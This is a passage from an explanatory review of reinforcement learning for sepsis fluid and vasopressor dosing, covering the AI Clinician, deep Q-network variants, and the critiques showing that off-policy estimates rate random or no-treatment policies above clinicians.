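A program that clusters states would replace each one with its cluster number. The patient's final record would carry the reward of +100 or −100. *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* uses about 215,000 state-to-state records extracted from MIMIC-III.

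## The case that records can teach better dosing than current practice

Researchers who favour learning from records point out how little any one doctor can learn from experience. In *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London's announcement of the AI Clinician, Wighton quotes two of its senior developers. Anthony Gordon says that the system could learn from "far more patients than any doctor could see in a lifetime", and that doctors remember recent or unusual cases best, while the system weights all patients equally. Aldo Faisal says that an intensive-care doctor sees about 15,000 patients in a career, and puts the system's experience at nearly 100,000. His figure for the system is too high because it includes patients used only to test the finished policy. The system learned from 13,666 admissions, all of patients with sepsis. If about a third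 of a doctor's patients have sepsis, as in the Boston data, that is still nearly three careers' worth of sepsis patients.

Randomised trials are the usual remedy for limited experience, but a trial compares two strategies and measures the average difference. If a higher dose saved one patient in twenty and killed another one in twenty, the trial would show no difference in mortality. Komorowski and colleagues, replying to critics in 2019, point out that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and think each patient probably needs an individual target that changes over time. No one could run a trial for every combination of age, kidney function, lactate and current dose. Choi, Oh and colleagues add that it would be unethical to try unproven treatments on very large groups of patients (*Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy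 from treatment records*, 2024).

Intensive-care records contain thousands of treatment courses in which doctors gave similar patients different doses, along with the outcomes. Learning better dosing from these records doesn't require any one doctor to have made every decision well. Suppose some doctors start norepinephrine at the right time but wean too slowly, and others start too late but wean well. A program that applies the Bellman equation can combine the two good decisions even if no patient received both, because it values each treatment by the state it leads to and the best choice available from there.

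Supporters also think doctors focus too much on the next few hours. Komorowski and colleagues say clinicians often give too much fluid to raise blood pressure and urine output, although this may harm the organs later. They add that experienced doctors warn juniors against "making the numbers look good". Rewarding the program only for survival is meant to avoid this short-term focus.

### How the AI Clinician learned its policy

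The founding study for this view is the AI Clinician paper, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They used one database to train and select models, and a second for the final test.

| | MIMIC-III | eRI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Learning and model choice | Final test |
| Admissions | 17,083 | 79,073 |
| Intensive care units | 5 | 128 |
| Mean age | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Mean SOFA score at the start | 7.2 | 6.4 |
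| Received vasopressors | 35.3% | 30.2% |
| Died in hospital | 11.3% | 16.4% |
| Died within 90 days | 18.9% | Not available |

The team counted what followed each of the 25 treatments in each of the 750 states. From these counts they built a transition matrix, a table of estimated probabilities used in place of the unknown P(s′ | s, a).

As a check, they used the matrix to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the comparison data, and simulated stays averaged 14.5 steps, against 14.4. The matrix therefore reproduces the average course of patients under clinicians' usual treatment. The check doesn't test the predictions that a new policy depends on, which are those for patients treated differently.

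The team next estimated how good the clinicians' decisions were. They replayed 500,000 patient histories, drawn repeatedly from the training records, and after each step adjusted the value of the treatment given:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is the treatment the clinician gave next, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the adjustment. The rule is called SARSA, for state, action, reward, state, action. Because it uses the clinician's next choice instead of the best one, it measures the value of continuing with ordinary care. The team used rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

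To find a better policy they used policy iteration, which alternates between two operations. The first, evaluation, works out the value of every state if doctors follow the current policy:

V(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, π(s)) [ R(s′) + γ V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of state s, π(s) is the treatment the policy gives there, and R(s′) is the reward for reaching the next state. The second operation, improvement, switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, given the values just calculated. The program starts from a random policy and stops when no switch would improve the policy.

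An invented example with two states and no discounting shows why one round is not enough. Of patients in shock, 60% survive if they receive more fluid. If they receive more vasopressor instead, 80% move to the "recovering" state and 20% die. Of recovering patients, 70% survive if the doctor keeps the dose the same, and 90% survive if the doctor reduces it.

| Round | Policy: in shock; recovering | Value: in shock; recovering | Improvement |
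|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fluid; hold | 20; 40 | Switch to reducing the dose (80 beats 40) |
| 2 | Fluid; reduce | 20; 80 | Switch to vasopressor (44 beats 20) |
| 3 | Vasopressor; reduce | 44; 80 | None, so stop |

In round 1, giving vasopressor to the patient in shock is worth only 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12, so the program continues to choose fluid. Vasopressor becomes the better choice only after the program finds the right way to wean. The AI Clinician used the same procedure with 750 states and up to 25 treatments in each.

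Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy stayed fairly close to practice. They report in their reply that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, clinicians had chosen it at most 5% of the time, so the evidence for those recommendations comes from a small minority of patients.

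### One model out of 500

The clusters depend on which patients are in the training set and where the clustering starts. The team therefore repeated the whole procedure 500 times, each time learning a policy from a random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients and evaluating it on the remaining 20%.

The team evaluated the policies by weighted importance sampling, which reweights the records of past patients. If a policy always gave its recommended treatment, a patient's record would drop to zero weight at the first step where the clinician did something else. The team therefore scored a softened version of each policy, which gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time and the other treatments the remaining 1%. They also recalculated each estimate on many random resamples of the patients (bootstrapping) to see how much it varied.

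The team chose the model whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value. Once they had built enough models, the best lower bound for a learned policy was above the highest upper bound for the clinicians. However, the best of 500 estimates usually owes something to luck. The team also kept one learned policy fixed and described the clinicians' behaviour using 500 different clusterings. The learned policy's lower bound exceeded the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of them, so in about a third of cases its advantage was not clear by the team's own standard.

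The policy was learned without data from the eRI patients. On their data, the median estimated value, on a scale from −100 to +100, was 84.5 for the learned policy (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7) and 56.9 for the clinicians (54.7 to 58.8). Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%. The eRI patients' actual hospital mortality was 16.4%, not 22%, so the values can be used to rank the two policies but not to count lives saved.

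The team also tested whether the program had benefited from laboratory results that doctors did not yet have. When they moved the slower tests four hours later in the eRI data, the estimate barely changed, at 85.1.

### Less fluid, more vasopressor

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the eRI patients received. Clinicians gave these patients a vasopressor 17% of the time, and the policy would have done so 30% of the time. When the vasopressor doses differed, the clinicians had given less than the policy recommended in 75% of cases. Among patients who received less than recommended, the median shortfall was 0.13 µg/kg/min, a little more than half of what the woman with pneumonia is receiving.

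Komorowski and colleagues stress that most of the extra patients would be on low doses, under 0.22 µg/kg/min. They propose changing the general strategy for sepsis so that doctors support the circulation early with a little vasopressor instead of large volumes of fluid, even in some patients who do not meet the definition of shock. They add that early norepinephrine improved the control of shock in a 2019 randomised trial.

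The result that drew the most attention was that mortality was lowest when patients received the doses the policy recommended. For both fluid and vasopressor, mortality rose as the dose given moved further above or below the recommendation. Clinicians gave doses very close to the recommendation 58% of the time for vasopressor and about 36% of the time for fluid.

Much of the vasopressor agreement concerns patients who needed none. If clinicians gave the drug 17% of the time and the policy would have given it 30% of the time, they agreed on giving none at least 53% of the time, which is more than nine-tenths of the 58% agreement. Patients who need no vasopressor are generally less ill, so their low mortality is little evidence that the policy chooses good doses for patients in shock. The comparison also averages the dose gap over each patient's stay. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that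 a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match, and that adding up the absolute gaps gives a different result.

### From 750 states to a neural network

Sorting patients into 750 states treats everyone in the same state as identical. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues had already tried to avoid this in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which built on an early version of the AI Clinician from 2016. They trained a neural network to estimate the value of each of the 25 treatments from 47 measurements for each four-hour window. The data came from 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III, and the reward was +15 for leaving hospital alive and −15 for dying there.

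The basic method trains a deep Q-network until its estimates satisfy the Bellman equation as nearly as possible. A known weakness is that the "max" in that equation favours overestimates. Suppose two doses are both truly worth 10, and the network estimates them at 12 and 9. The maximum is 12, and the program passes the excess of 2 back to earlier states. A program that plays a game would try the overrated move, lose and correct its estimate, but a program that learns from stored records can't test its estimates this way.

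Raghu and colleagues used a "double" network to reduce the problem. It has a main network with weights θ and a slower-moving copy, the target network, with weights θ′. The main network picks the best next treatment and the target network values it:

target = r + γ Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ′)

The term "argmax" means the treatment with the highest estimated value. If the main network picks the dose it rates at 12 and the target network rates that dose at 10.5, the target uses 10.5. One round of training goes as follows:

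1. Draw a batch of records, each with a state, a treatment, a reward and the next state, and draw more often those on which the network made large errors before.
2. Calculate the target for each record.
3. Adjust θ to reduce the squared difference between the target and Q(s, a; θ).
4. Every so often, move θ′ towards θ.

The team also penalised estimates beyond ±15, because no patient's return can lie outside that range.

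The network is also "duelling", meaning it splits each estimate into two parts, Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a). V(s) is how well the patient is doing, and A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better or worse a treatment is than the alternatives. A patient about to go home will probably survive on any reasonable dose, and the split lets the network learn this once instead of separately for all 25 treatments.

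To express the result as deaths, the researchers estimated returns under the clinicians' policy and calculated the share of patients who died at each level of return. They then estimated the learned policy's average return and found the mortality associated with it. Estimated mortality was 13.9% for the clinicians, 12.8% for the network, and 11.2% for a second version that first compressed the measurements with another network. The larger of the two estimated gains is therefore 2.7 percentage points. The paper's headline range of 1.8 to 3.6 matches the smallest and largest gaps that the margins of error allow around that estimate. The method assumes that a given return means the same mortality under a new policy as under the clinicians' policy.

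Later that year the same group published a second version, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), which gave rewards during treatment for falling SOFA scores and lactate. Lactate counts for much more than SOFA. If lactate is in its usual units, a rise of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by about 1.5, as much as a 12-point rise in the SOFA score.

The more useful addition was a breakdown by severity. At SOFA scores of 5 to 15, mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses matched the network's. Below 5, few patients died and the dose made no clear difference. Above 15, mortality was not lowest where the doses matched, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of data. They suggest that doctors should perhaps not rely on the policy for these patients. This limitation is serious because these patients most urgently need the right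 vasopressor dose.

### Adding clinicians' decisions

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise in optimal treatment*, made two changes to the duelling double network. The first concerns the target. They argue that taking the plain maximum overestimates values and that the double network underestimates them, so they take a weighted average of the two:

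next-state value = p × max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ′) + (1 − p) × Q(s′, argmax_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ′)

The program recalculates the weight p as it learns, and by the end of training p was close to 0.5.

The second change, the "human expertise", applies when a patient's SOFA score is below 5. The target then uses the treatment the clinician actually gave next, as SARSA does, instead of the treatment the network prefers. This changes how the program values treatments in mild cases but does not force it to copy the clinician's dose. Wu and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that Raghu and colleagues found better survival in mild cases where the two policies were similar. But Raghu and colleagues found that pattern at medium SOFA scores and described the results below 5 as less informative.

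The estimated survival rates on MIMIC-III are very high.

| Policy | Patient variables | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | — | 83.26% |
| Duelling double network | 45 | 89.35% |
| Duelling double network | 37 | 96.48% |
| With the weighted target | 37 | 97.49% |
| With the weighted target and clinicians' decisions | 37 | 97.81% |

Wu and colleagues describe the gain over clinicians as 17.5%, a relative figure equal to 14.6 percentage points. Estimated mortality falls from 16.7% to 2.2%, which would mean that better dosing of fluids and vasopressors could prevent about seven in eight deaths. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had all failed, so an effect of this size would need very strong evidence.

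The human expertise accounts for only 0.3 points of the gain. The largest step, about 7 points, comes from dropping eight variables, though much of it seems to reflect how returns were converted into survival. A plain deep Q-network with 37 variables had a lower expected return than the duelling double network with 45 (20.92 against 21.52), yet its estimated survival was higher (94.29% against 89.35%). Wu and colleagues also tested the final policy on 1,500 eRI patients, chosen because they had fewer missing values, and estimated survival at 95.83%.

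### The estimate of 10 points

Choi and colleagues went back to learning from outcomes alone. They think human understanding of sepsis is too incomplete to guide the program and could lead to a worse policy. They trained a duelling double network on 16,744 MIMIC-III admissions and tested it on another 4,183. The reward was +1 for survival to 90 days and −1 for death.

Their main addition is a "highlight coefficient", h, which they set at 100. It makes the network respond strongly to the real outcome at the end of a stay and weakly to its own estimates in between:

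loss = [ Q(s, a)/h − ( r + (γ/h) Q_target ) ]²

Q_target is the target network's value for the next step. Multiplying the terms inside the brackets by h gives Q(s, a) − (h r + γ Q_target), which is the ordinary error with a reward of ±100 instead of ±1. The coefficient can therefore make training faster or more stable, but it does not change which policy is best in principle. If the estimates go beyond the possible range, the researchers stop training and restart with a larger h.

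The abstract reports an estimated survival rate "up to 10.03%" higher, which is the percentage-point difference between 86.48% for the learned policy and 76.45% for all patients in the dataset. The 86.48% comes from the best of 500 trained models. The median model reached 84.35%, a gain of 7.9 points. In 2,000 further tests of the best model, each on a random half of 14,875 patients from the eICU database, the median gain was 7.0 points. The reported gain of 9.81 points comes from the most favourable test.

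Choi and colleagues calculated survival under the policy by counting how many patients lived when their doctors had given the recommended dose. They consider this more reliable than converting estimated returns, because it uses actual deaths and survivals. But the patients it compares may have differed in severity from the start. Doctors gave no vasopressor in 84% of the four-hour windows, and the policy agreed with them in about 67% of those. In the other windows it agreed only about 20% of the time. By these figures, in roughly 19 of every 20 windows where the policy and the doctors agreed on vasopressor dose, the doctors gave none and the policy recommended none.

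The learned policy gave vasopressors in 40% of windows, compared with 16% for the doctors. Where doctors gave a medium dose, it tended to choose a high or a low one. It also gave higher doses to patients who were older or had higher blood urea nitrogen, a sign of poor kidney function. Choi and colleagues suggest that short, intensive treatment might damage the immune system less than a moderate dose over a long period, but they have not tested this idea and offer it for further study.

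### How far the learned policies agree

If the records contain a clear lesson about dosing, different systems that learn from them should reach similar conclusions. The four systems below all learned from MIMIC-III.

| System | Estimated mortality, clinicians and policy | Vasopressor use |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues, first version | 13.9% and 11.2% (in hospital) | Sparing, much like the clinicians' |
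| AI Clinician | Not converted into deaths | 30% of the time, against 17% (eRI) |
| Wu and colleagues | 16.7% and 2.2% (90 days) | Higher doses than the clinicians' |
| Choi and colleagues, median model | 23.6% and 15.7% (90 days) | 40% of windows, against 16% |

Three of the four favour more vasopressor, which gives the low-fluid, early-vasopressor strategy some support. They are not independent, though, because they share a hospital and much of the data preparation. The estimated benefit ranges from under 3 points to more than 14. Different outcomes and patient groups explain part of this range, but most of the patients are the same, so much of it must come from differences in the methods of learning and estimation.

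Even critics of the AI Clinician have tried to learn doses from the same records. In *Learning to Treat Hypotensive Episodes in Sepsis Patients*, Jeter, Lehman and colleagues learned a policy from the records of 5,366 patients, using hourly steps, continuous doses and a reward that combined blood pressure, urine output and organ function. They estimated that the policy would improve survival by about 3%. On average, it gave the first large dose of fluid one hour after sepsis was diagnosed, compared with four hours for clinicians.

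Later researchers have mostly replaced the learning algorithm. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) combined a neural network with a physiological model of the circulation. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) estimated the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average. *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a method designed for continuous doses. The 2025 OVISS study narrowed the question to when to start one drug, vasopressin.

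The more important change since 2017 has been to limit how far a policy can depart from what doctors did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their network can misjudge treatments that are rare in the records. Xu and colleagues train their 2026 policy with batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only treatments that clinicians were reasonably likely to give a patient in the same state. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses a pessimistic method that penalizes treatments with little support in the data, and measures both the policy's quality and its agreement with clinicians.

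In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes likely treatments from the usual 25, and a second program selects the one with the highest estimated long-term value. The language model writes its explanation after the selection, so the explanation cannot influence the dose.

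These restraints do not guarantee good medicine, because a program can imitate doctors closely without learning why they make their decisions. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), which still prepares its data as the AI Clinician did, argues that the standard measures cannot detect whether a policy respects clinical principles. It proposes an audit that changes a patient's physiological values in controlled ways and checks whether the policy's response follows the treatment guidelines.

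### From estimates to a prospective test

The developers of these systems generally claim less than their headline figures suggest. Komorowski and colleagues call the AI Clinician a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly, and acknowledge that this first model may have learned some wrong decisions. Choi and colleagues say their model, which does not account for side effects, is "not yet ready for direct clinical use".

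The case for testing a learned dosing policy rests on the scale of sepsis. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2018 that lowering sepsis mortality by even a small percentage would save several tens of thousands of lives a year worldwide. A policy could therefore be far less effective than its developers estimate and still be worth having, as long as its true effect is not harmful.

Komorowski (2020), in *Clinical management of sepsis can be improved by artificial intelligence*, sets out the steps for testing an algorithm. Researchers would first check it on records from other hospitals. It would then run in "silent" mode, receiving live data without influencing care, while off-duty clinicians review its suggestions. A randomised trial would then compare doctors working alone with doctors who have the algorithm's advice. The developers would also have to show that the system can explain its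 recommendations, state how uncertain they are, and detect when its own behaviour goes wrong. Komorowski expects most published algorithms to fail at some stage, as most candidate drugs do, but thinks researchers will succeed if they test enough of them. Garnacho-Montero and Martín-Loeches (2020) took the opposite side in a paired editorial with the same title.

When Imperial announced the AI Clinician, the team planned to try it in British hospitals, and Faisal said they were seeking to commercialise it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* later reported an experiment that used 24 patient scenarios, built from the Boston records, to study how the system's suggestions affected doctors' prescriptions. Such an experiment can show whether doctors follow the advice, but not whether patients do better as a result.

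## The case that the reported gains are not evidence of benefit

Critics argue that a learned policy can score above clinicians for reasons unrelated to patient survival. The cohort may contain many patients who needed little treatment, the reward may favour something other than survival, and the estimate may depend mostly on unusual patients. Researchers may also have left out simple policies that would have scored just as well. If a plainly bad policy also outscores clinicians on the same test, a learned policy's higher score is weak evidence that it would benefit patients.

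### A policy of giving nothing

A few months after the AI Clinician was published, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, drew attention to a figure in the original paper. For each of their 500 models, Komorowski and colleagues had scored the clinicians' policy, the learned policy, random treatment, and a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone. In most of the models, the policy of giving neither scored higher than the clinicians' policy.

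Weighted importance sampling explains this odd result. It gives weight to past patients whose treatment matched the policy. The only patients who match a no-treatment policy are those whose clinicians gave them none, mostly because they were less ill. The woman with pneumonia would get almost no weight because she was on norepinephrine.

Komorowski and colleagues gave much the same explanation in their reply, and concluded that nobody should compare the no-treatment score with the others. They denied that the AI Clinician's score benefits in the same way. They argued that it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give, and that the clinicians' policy scored lowest of the three even though it is closer to giving nothing. The first point is fair, because the learned policy's higher score does not come simply from withholding drugs. The second is weaker, because an estimate of the clinicians'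 own policy uses every patient and so involves no selection, however little treatment they give. The AI Clinician's score would still benefit from selection if the patients whose treatment happened to match its advice were healthier than the rest, and the reply does not compare the severity of illness in the two groups.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the method, using hourly steps and their smaller cohort, in which every patient had received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died. The best learned policy scored about 40 on the scale from −100 to +100, which the team translates into a mortality of roughly 30%. So the critics' own rerun also produced an apparent reduction in mortality, of about ten percentage points.

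Jeter and colleagues then looked at the policy's advice for one patient, whose mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg for much of the time between hours 20 and 35. The policy recommended neither fluid nor vasopressor during that period. They partly blame the reward, which was based only on survival at 90 days and so gave no direct signal that vasopressors correct low pressure. They also worry that using four-hour averages could encourage the opposite mistake of giving vasopressors to patients with normal pressure.

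Komorowski and colleagues answered that a "single cherry-picked trajectory" from a different model and cohort is not evidence about the AI Clinician. They added that this patient's clinicians had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and suspected that external factors explained it. One patient is too little evidence to condemn the original system, but the example shows that a policy learned in a similar way can score well and still give advice that few clinicians would defend. And if something outside the data explained the clinicians' decisions, a program trained on those data will misinterpret the decisions.

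### Low mortality where doses agree

The AI Clinician's best-known result was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested this kind of evidence on 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote the paper.

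The team learned a policy and plotted mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, and mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They then drew the same plot for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated patients. Both curves were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three were indistinguishable.

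Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill and receive no vasopressor, and 5% of them die. The other 200 are in shock and receive one, and 40% of them die. A policy of never giving the drug matches the clinicians' decisions only for the first group, so mortality is 5% where they agree and 40% where they differ. A plot of mortality against the difference between the policy's dose and the clinicians' dose would therefore make withholding vasopressors look safe, although nobody knows how the 200 would have fared without them.

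Random policies produce the same shape because of how researchers group the doses. In Luo and colleagues' version of the AI Clinician's grid, the median doses for the five vasopressor levels are 0, 0.044, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.90 µg/kg/min. If a patient received 2.0 µg/kg/min, the gap between the recommended and received doses is 1.7 to 2.0 for any of the four lower levels. The gap therefore mostly reflects how much drug the patient received, and so how ill the patient was.

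The curves also differed between databases. Jeter and colleagues noted that in MIMIC-III, mortality nearly doubled among patients who received 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended, while in eRI a shortfall of that size made no difference. Komorowski and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the smaller MIMIC-III test set (3,417 patients, compared with about 80,000 in eRI) and partly to real uncertainty about whether restricting fluid is harmful, but neither explanation makes the curves better evidence for the recommended dose.

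Researchers have continued to use such comparisons. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower where clinicians' doses were close to the model's. Tan and colleagues adjusted for severity, but this can account only for the severity that the records capture. The estimated gains are now also cited in other research. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI recommendations, cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

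### Questions to ask about a reported gain

Gottesman and colleagues found that some scores were implausibly high. With their discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score about 51 out of 100. One method, which predicts returns from a model of the patients, gave the learned policy about 70. To earn that score, the policy would have to save everyone and also cut the average stay by more than half.

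The recommendations were also unstable. The team sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with the same patients and learning method but different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%.

The program's choices also depended on which treatments were available to it. When it controlled only ventilation, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than clinicians did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only treatment it could select. The excess disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

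The paper ends with recommendations for researchers, and in January 2019 Gottesman, Komorowski, Faisal and others published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare in *Nature Medicine*. A reader can turn the 2018 recommendations into questions about any study:

- Did the program have all the information that influenced the clinicians' decisions? Statistics alone can't confirm this, so people who know the disease have to judge it.
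- Did clinicians often give the recommended treatment to similar patients? Programs easily become too optimistic about treatments that hardly anyone tried. For almost a third of the AI Clinician's states, the answer is no.
- How many patients does the estimate rest on? In the 2018 analysis, only 25 of 3,855 test patients carried any weight, and they stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, against 13 for all patients.
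- Which measurements drive the recommendations, and do they make clinical sense?
- Did clinicians check the states and the reward, as well as the final policy?

### How design choices change the policy

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues measured how much a learned policy depends on design choices that researchers could reasonably make differently. They trained a duelling double network, the type Raghu and colleagues used, on 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III. Their standard version used hourly steps, a summary of each patient's history that included past treatment, and a reward based on changes in the predicted risk of death within 30 days. They then changed one choice at a time and recorded how often the resulting policy recommended each treatment.

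| Change to the standard version | Effect on the recommendations |
|---|---|
| Omit past treatment from the state | Some vasopressor at every step; vasopressor dosing up 1.6–1.8 times and fluid dosing up 1.7–3.1 times |
| Four-hour steps | Vasopressors 40% more often; fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on long-term survival and final SOFA score | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum 40% of the time |
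| A different type of network to summarise the history | Fluid much more often |
| A different random starting point | Different vasopressor doses, with similar estimated value |

Without data on past treatment, a program overestimates the benefit of giving more fluid. Clinicians hold back when a patient has already had a great deal of fluid, and such patients tend to do worse, so the program's data show patients who receive less now dying more often. Lu and colleagues point out that all three earlier deep Q-networks for sepsis left past treatment out of the state. Tan and colleagues' newer set of variables only partly corrects this.

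Changing the random starting point produced quite different vasopressor policies with similar estimated values, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one over another. This result is harder to dismiss as a design mistake. The estimates may be too crude to separate good policies from bad ones, or many dosing policies may lead to similar survival, which would fit the trials that found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets. Neither explanation supports a claim that one particular policy would save many lives.

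The most worrying result is that the networks were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5, but rarely gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor, as doctors commonly did. Gottesman and colleagues also saw their policies recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. In the records, nearly all such patients were treated aggressively and many died. The program therefore rates minimal treatment, which was almost never tried, above aggressive treatment.

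Lu and colleagues compared recommendations, not patients' outcomes. A policy that improves on clinicians' decisions must differ from them somewhere, so a difference alone is not a fault. But the recommendations undertreated the sickest patients and overtreated the least sick. Confounding by indication would produce this pattern, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it is a cause.

### Random doses, fixed doses and imitation

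Few studies had checked how very simple policies score on the same tests. Luo and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning algorithms with a network trained to imitate clinicians and with five policies that ignore the patient's condition. They used three rewards, nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The Oxford doctoral thesis *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) presents the same experiments.

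The scores in the table come from weighted importance sampling, after the team adjusted its estimates of how likely clinicians were to give each treatment to match the data better. The early-warning reward uses NEWS2, a British score based on vital signs, and subtracts points at each step for a higher risk of death.

| Policy | Survival reward | SOFA and lactate reward | Early-warning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
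| Clinicians | 61.5 | 9.5 | −4.39 |
| No fluid or vasopressor | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.57 |
| Highest dose of both | −90.5 | −9.4 | −4.60 |
| One of those two extremes, at random | 84.3 | 13.3 | −4.57 |
| Any of the 25 treatments, at random | 86.0 | 14.3 | −4.47 |
| Random, in the proportions seen in the data | 86.9 | 16.4 | −3.78 |

With the survival reward, four of the five simple policies scored higher than the clinicians. Ignoring discounting, the score for random treatment corresponds to about 93% survival, compared with 81% for the clinicians. That score is also slightly above the AI Clinician's median of 84.5 on eRI. The two scores come from different patients, so they can't be used to rank the policies, but since random treatment can score this high, a score in the mid-80s is weak evidence of benefit.

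Giving every patient the highest dose of both treatments has an estimated mortality of about 95% on this scale, probably because only extremely ill patients were treated that way. A policy that chooses at random between no treatment and the maximum dose gets the same score as one that never treats, likely because the same lightly treated patients carry nearly all the weight in both estimates.

Changing the estimator can reverse the ranking. Luo and colleagues also used a "doubly robust" method, which combines the weights with a model of expected returns. With the early-warning reward, all ten policies scored higher than the clinicians, including the one that gives every patient the highest dose of both treatments. With the survival reward, all five simple policies scored near zero, far below the clinicians' 61.5.

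The best learning algorithm also changed with the reward. The algorithm that came first on the most measures was an ordinary deep Q-network with the early-warning reward and conservative Q-learning, which deliberately lowers its estimates for unfamiliar treatments, with the survival reward. With the SOFA reward, imitating clinicians beat all four learning algorithms. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup) argues that reward design is the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in clinical care, and that researchers should test and publish rewards as work in its own right.

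Luo and colleagues did find some results in favour of reinforcement learning. In another set of results with the survival reward, the learning algorithms generally beat the simple policies. They also divided the test patients into 12 groups by how fast their early-warning score changed and how much it fluctuated. Among patients who improved fastest with large fluctuations, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, against −3.01 for imitation and −3.41 for the clinicians. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that learned policies may help particular kinds of patient. However, a clinician couldn't use these groups at the bedside, because they depend on how the patient's score later changes. The thesis suggests grouping patients by their condition at the start instead.

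The learning programs in these experiments had only a single linear layer, so a more capable network might have done better. But a better network would not make the estimates reliable, because even a random policy, which uses no network, scored higher than the clinicians.

### Which faults researchers can repair

Researchers can fix several of these problems without new data. They can include past treatment in the state, train from many starting points, restrict the policy to treatments clinicians commonly gave, and report how random and fixed policies score. Luo did some of this for insulin dosing in 8,472 intensive-care stays, using simple policies as a check when choosing an estimator. The more cautious learned policies then performed about as well as clinicians, which is a much smaller claim than most sepsis studies make.

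Lu and colleagues propose using the instability to filter recommendations. Researchers could look for those that stay the same across many versions of a program, ask clinicians whether they are plausible, and estimate their effects with more established statistical methods. This would remove advice that depends on an arbitrary choice of network, but not a bias that every version learns from the same records.

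That bias is the hardest fault to repair because it comes from reasons for treatment that the records leave out. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied a standard check to the AI Clinician's version of the problem. If the recorded variables explain why clinicians treated patients differently, weighting each patient by the inverse probability of the treatment they received should make differently treated groups look alike.

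The groups still differed by more than the usual limit. In the test patients, weighting improved the match for only the first two four-hour steps, in stays of up to 18 steps. When the only treatments were five fluid levels, it helped for four steps. Two common ways of controlling extreme weights seemed to work for longer, but over many steps they weight all patients almost equally, which amounts to no adjustment. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the existing studies carry a high risk of bias or the check fails over so many steps. In either case, the studies cannot be considered statistically robust. Passing the check is also necessary but not sufficient for a valid estimate.

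The sceptics' evidence is strongest against the methods used to evaluate policies. If a random policy outscores clinicians, the score is unreliable, but the true effect of a learned policy is still unknown, and some learned policies may be better than current practice. Gottesman and colleagues want researchers to keep using the records, and compare abandoning them to telling a clinician never to learn from colleagues. They think current methods are well suited to recommending treatments for a clinician to consider, or to suggesting small changes in practice for further study.

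## The case for giving the algorithm a smaller role

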